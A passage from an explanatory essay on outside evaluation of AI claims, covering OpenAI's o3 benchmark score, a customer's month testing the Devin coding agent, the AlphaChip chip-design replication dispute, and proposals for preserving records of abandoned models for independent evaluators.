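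These explanations are convincing, and there is no good evidence that OpenAI cheated. Its 25% score was probably real, but it came from a system that customers never got, much like the rating Meta advertised for its experimental version of Maverick. Epoch's test was valuable because it measured the product people could use.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access before they took part, and to publish such arrangements without being asked. It has since stated on its benchmark pages which problems OpenAI can see. Later models have scored far higher than either of o3's results, so the case is now useful only for what it shows about the arrangement.

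### A month with Devin

Customers can sometimes test a product without any special arrangement. Devin, made by Cognition, was one of the first agents sold as a software engineer. It went on general sale in December 2024 for $500 a month. A small team at the research company Answer.AI used it for a month and in January published *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025).

The team gave Devin 20 tasks, which included starting new projects, doing research and modifying existing code. Devin succeeded at 3 and failed at 14, and the other 3 results were unclear. Two of the successes were the first tasks the team had tried, so Devin clearly succeeded at only 1 of the remaining 18. The team found no pattern that predicted which tasks would work, and it wasted a lot of time trying to rescue failing attempts.

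A test this small can reject an optimistic claim, but it can't measure a success rate precisely. Three successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 36%. If Devin's true rate were 50%, it would have had only about a 0.1% chance of 3 or fewer successes. If the unclear results count as successes, the total is 6, and the chance of 6 or fewer would be about 6%.

Another customer got a similar result. *Testing Devin* (2024) describes 10 tasks on a company's chat application, with one complete success, one partial success and a bill of $212. Neither test was blind or used a random sample of work, and in both cases the people who chose the tasks also graded them. But the testers had paid for Devin, wanted it to work and had no reason to hide its failures, so their reports were more useful to a prospective buyer than a demonstration by Cognition would have been.

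The results are now badly out of date. In a 2025 performance review, Cognition claimed that customers were accepting twice the share of Devin's proposed changes that they had a year earlier. Some of that increase could have come from customers learning which tasks to give Devin. The evidence from outside the company is stronger. By spring 2026, METR had found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. For example, they could recreate a complex program in another language without seeing its source code. They remained much weaker at tasks that needed strategic judgment.

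### Why AlphaChip is still disputed

Trying to check a company's work by repeating it can fail to change either side's mind, as happened in the dispute over Google's chip-design method. In 2021, Google researchers reported in Nature that AI could arrange the large blocks of a computer chip, mostly memory, in under six hours, and that its layouts were as good as or better than those of human experts. Google later named the method AlphaChip.

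AlphaChip places one block at a time and then receives a score based mainly on wire length and how crowded the layout is. Through reinforcement learning, it gets better scores with practice. Google first trained it on earlier designs for its own TPUs, so that it would start each new chip with some experience. Those designs were confidential, and Google did not release them.

A team at Google led by Satrajit Chatterjee wrote a paper arguing that older methods did better, but Google decided in 2022 that the paper did not meet its standards for publication. The company also dismissed Chatterjee, who sued.

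In 2023, Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested the code Google had released. Their paper, *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, reported that a commercial design tool generally did better than Google's method, and so did simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that tries random changes and mostly keeps the improvements. That year, Kahng retracted the favorable commentary he had written to accompany Google's paper in Nature.

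Anna Goldie, Azalia Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean responded for Google in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). They objected that the San Diego team had skipped the training on earlier chips, used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience and half as many GPUs, and stopped before the model had finished learning. The test chips also used older manufacturing technology than Google's. If AlphaChip's performance depends mainly on training on earlier chips, the team tested it without its main advantage.

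The San Diego team had a reasonable defense. It couldn't use Google's pre-trained model or its TPU designs, because Google hadn't released them. It had also consulted Google's engineers, and according to the page that came with the public code, training from scratch worked about as well as the paper's method for one test chip. When a team follows published instructions and gets poor results, those results are important evidence about the instructions, even if the original method works.

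Both sides have an interest in the result. Igor Markov, who published another critical review in 2024, works for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software. Goldie and Mirhoseini have since left Google and founded a company, Ricursive Intelligence, to design chips with AI.

Nature investigated the paper and did not retract it, and Google's team published an addendum in September 2024. Google also released a version of the model pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks, but recommended that users train it further on their own designs for the best results. The same argument can therefore recur, because a poor result may come from training on too few designs or the wrong ones. The San Diego group's updated assessment, published in 2025, was again unfavorable to Google's method.

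Google says that it has used AlphaChip in several generations of TPUs and that the resulting layouts had shorter wires than those by its own engineers. This is good evidence that Google finds the method useful, but it doesn't show that AlphaChip beats the best alternative given the same time and computing. The critics' results show that outsiders could not get the advertised advantage from the public materials, but not what happened inside Google. A neutral team could settle the matter if Google gave it access to recent TPU designs. The team would run AlphaChip and its rivals on the same designs, with computing budgets that both sides had accepted beforehand.

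### Evaluating a project that no longer exists

All these disputes were about something an outsider could still run, but an abandoned project may leave nothing to run. The company can delete the model, reuse the chips and move the engineers to other teams, and customers can't test a product that never went on sale. The company also has little reason to invite an evaluator in. An outsider's approval is of some use when a company launches a model, but the company doesn't need it for a model it has decided not to sell.

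Evaluators also have little reason to offer to test failed models. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time for organizations that specialize in testing the safety of advanced AI. They will understandably examine a powerful model that people are using before one that performed badly and is gone.

Keeping the evidence would not cost much. Behemoth's roughly two trillion parameters would take up 4 terabytes at two bytes each, which would cost about $80 a month to store at a typical cloud price of 2 cents per gigabyte. Keeping 100 checkpoints would cost around $96,000 a year, compared with an estimated $74 million for the main training run. Logs of the loss, restarts and test scores take up far less space. With the checkpoints and logs, an evaluator could check how well the model had performed and when it began to go wrong, even after the team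 had moved on. Companies may have good security reasons to delete a dangerous model's weights, but those reasons seldom apply to a record of its hardware failures.

An evaluator can't tell from logs alone what a company had hoped for. Before a very large training run, the company could privately register its target, budget and tests of success with the evaluator. The evaluator could keep them confidential for a year or two, by which time they would be worth much less to a competitor. The company could revise the target during the run, as long as it kept the original and dated the change.

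The evaluator needs the right to publish regardless of the result. METR's agreements in early 2026 partly secured this by removing the companies' power to approve its public report. Letting companies withdraw silently would defeat the purpose of evaluating failed projects, because those with the worst results would be the most likely to withdraw. Companies would have to give up that option before training began, when they still expected to succeed. They could still redact real secrets, but the evaluator would be free to state what kind of information was missing and whether it affected the conclusion.

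METR's assessment of the four companies could be adapted to do this. It was organized around the companies rather than particular launches, and it tested each one's most capable internal model. METR plans to repeat the exercise, so with the right timing it could examine a model that is never released. If it returned regularly, it could also ask what had happened to a model it tested last time. The companies accepted this scrutiny because it concerned safety. They face public pressure on safety and, according to Anthropic, have pledged under a White House accord to work with outside evaluators, but they have made no similar promise about projects that merely failed.
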